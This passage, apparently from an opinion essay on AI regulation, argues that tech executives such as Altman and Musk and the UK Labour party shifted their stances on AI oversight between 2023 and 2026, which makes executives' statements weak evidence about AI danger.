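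Company heads changed their positions more. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, lobbied against a safety provision the next year, and by September 2026 disagreed with the president about oversight. GZERO Media wrote in 2023 that Musk "has long played it both ways", and three years later he was on the same side as Altman. These reversals make executives' statements weak evidence for any side. A critic who trusted them would have concluded in 2023 that the danger was grave and in 2024 that it needed less attention from legislators, even though the models had become more capable in between.

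Labour's position also changed. Before the 2024 election it promised binding rules, roughly what Byrne is asking for now. In government it has adopted the argument that Britain should not act alone, while its prime minister considers the danger more urgent than Labour did when it made the promise.
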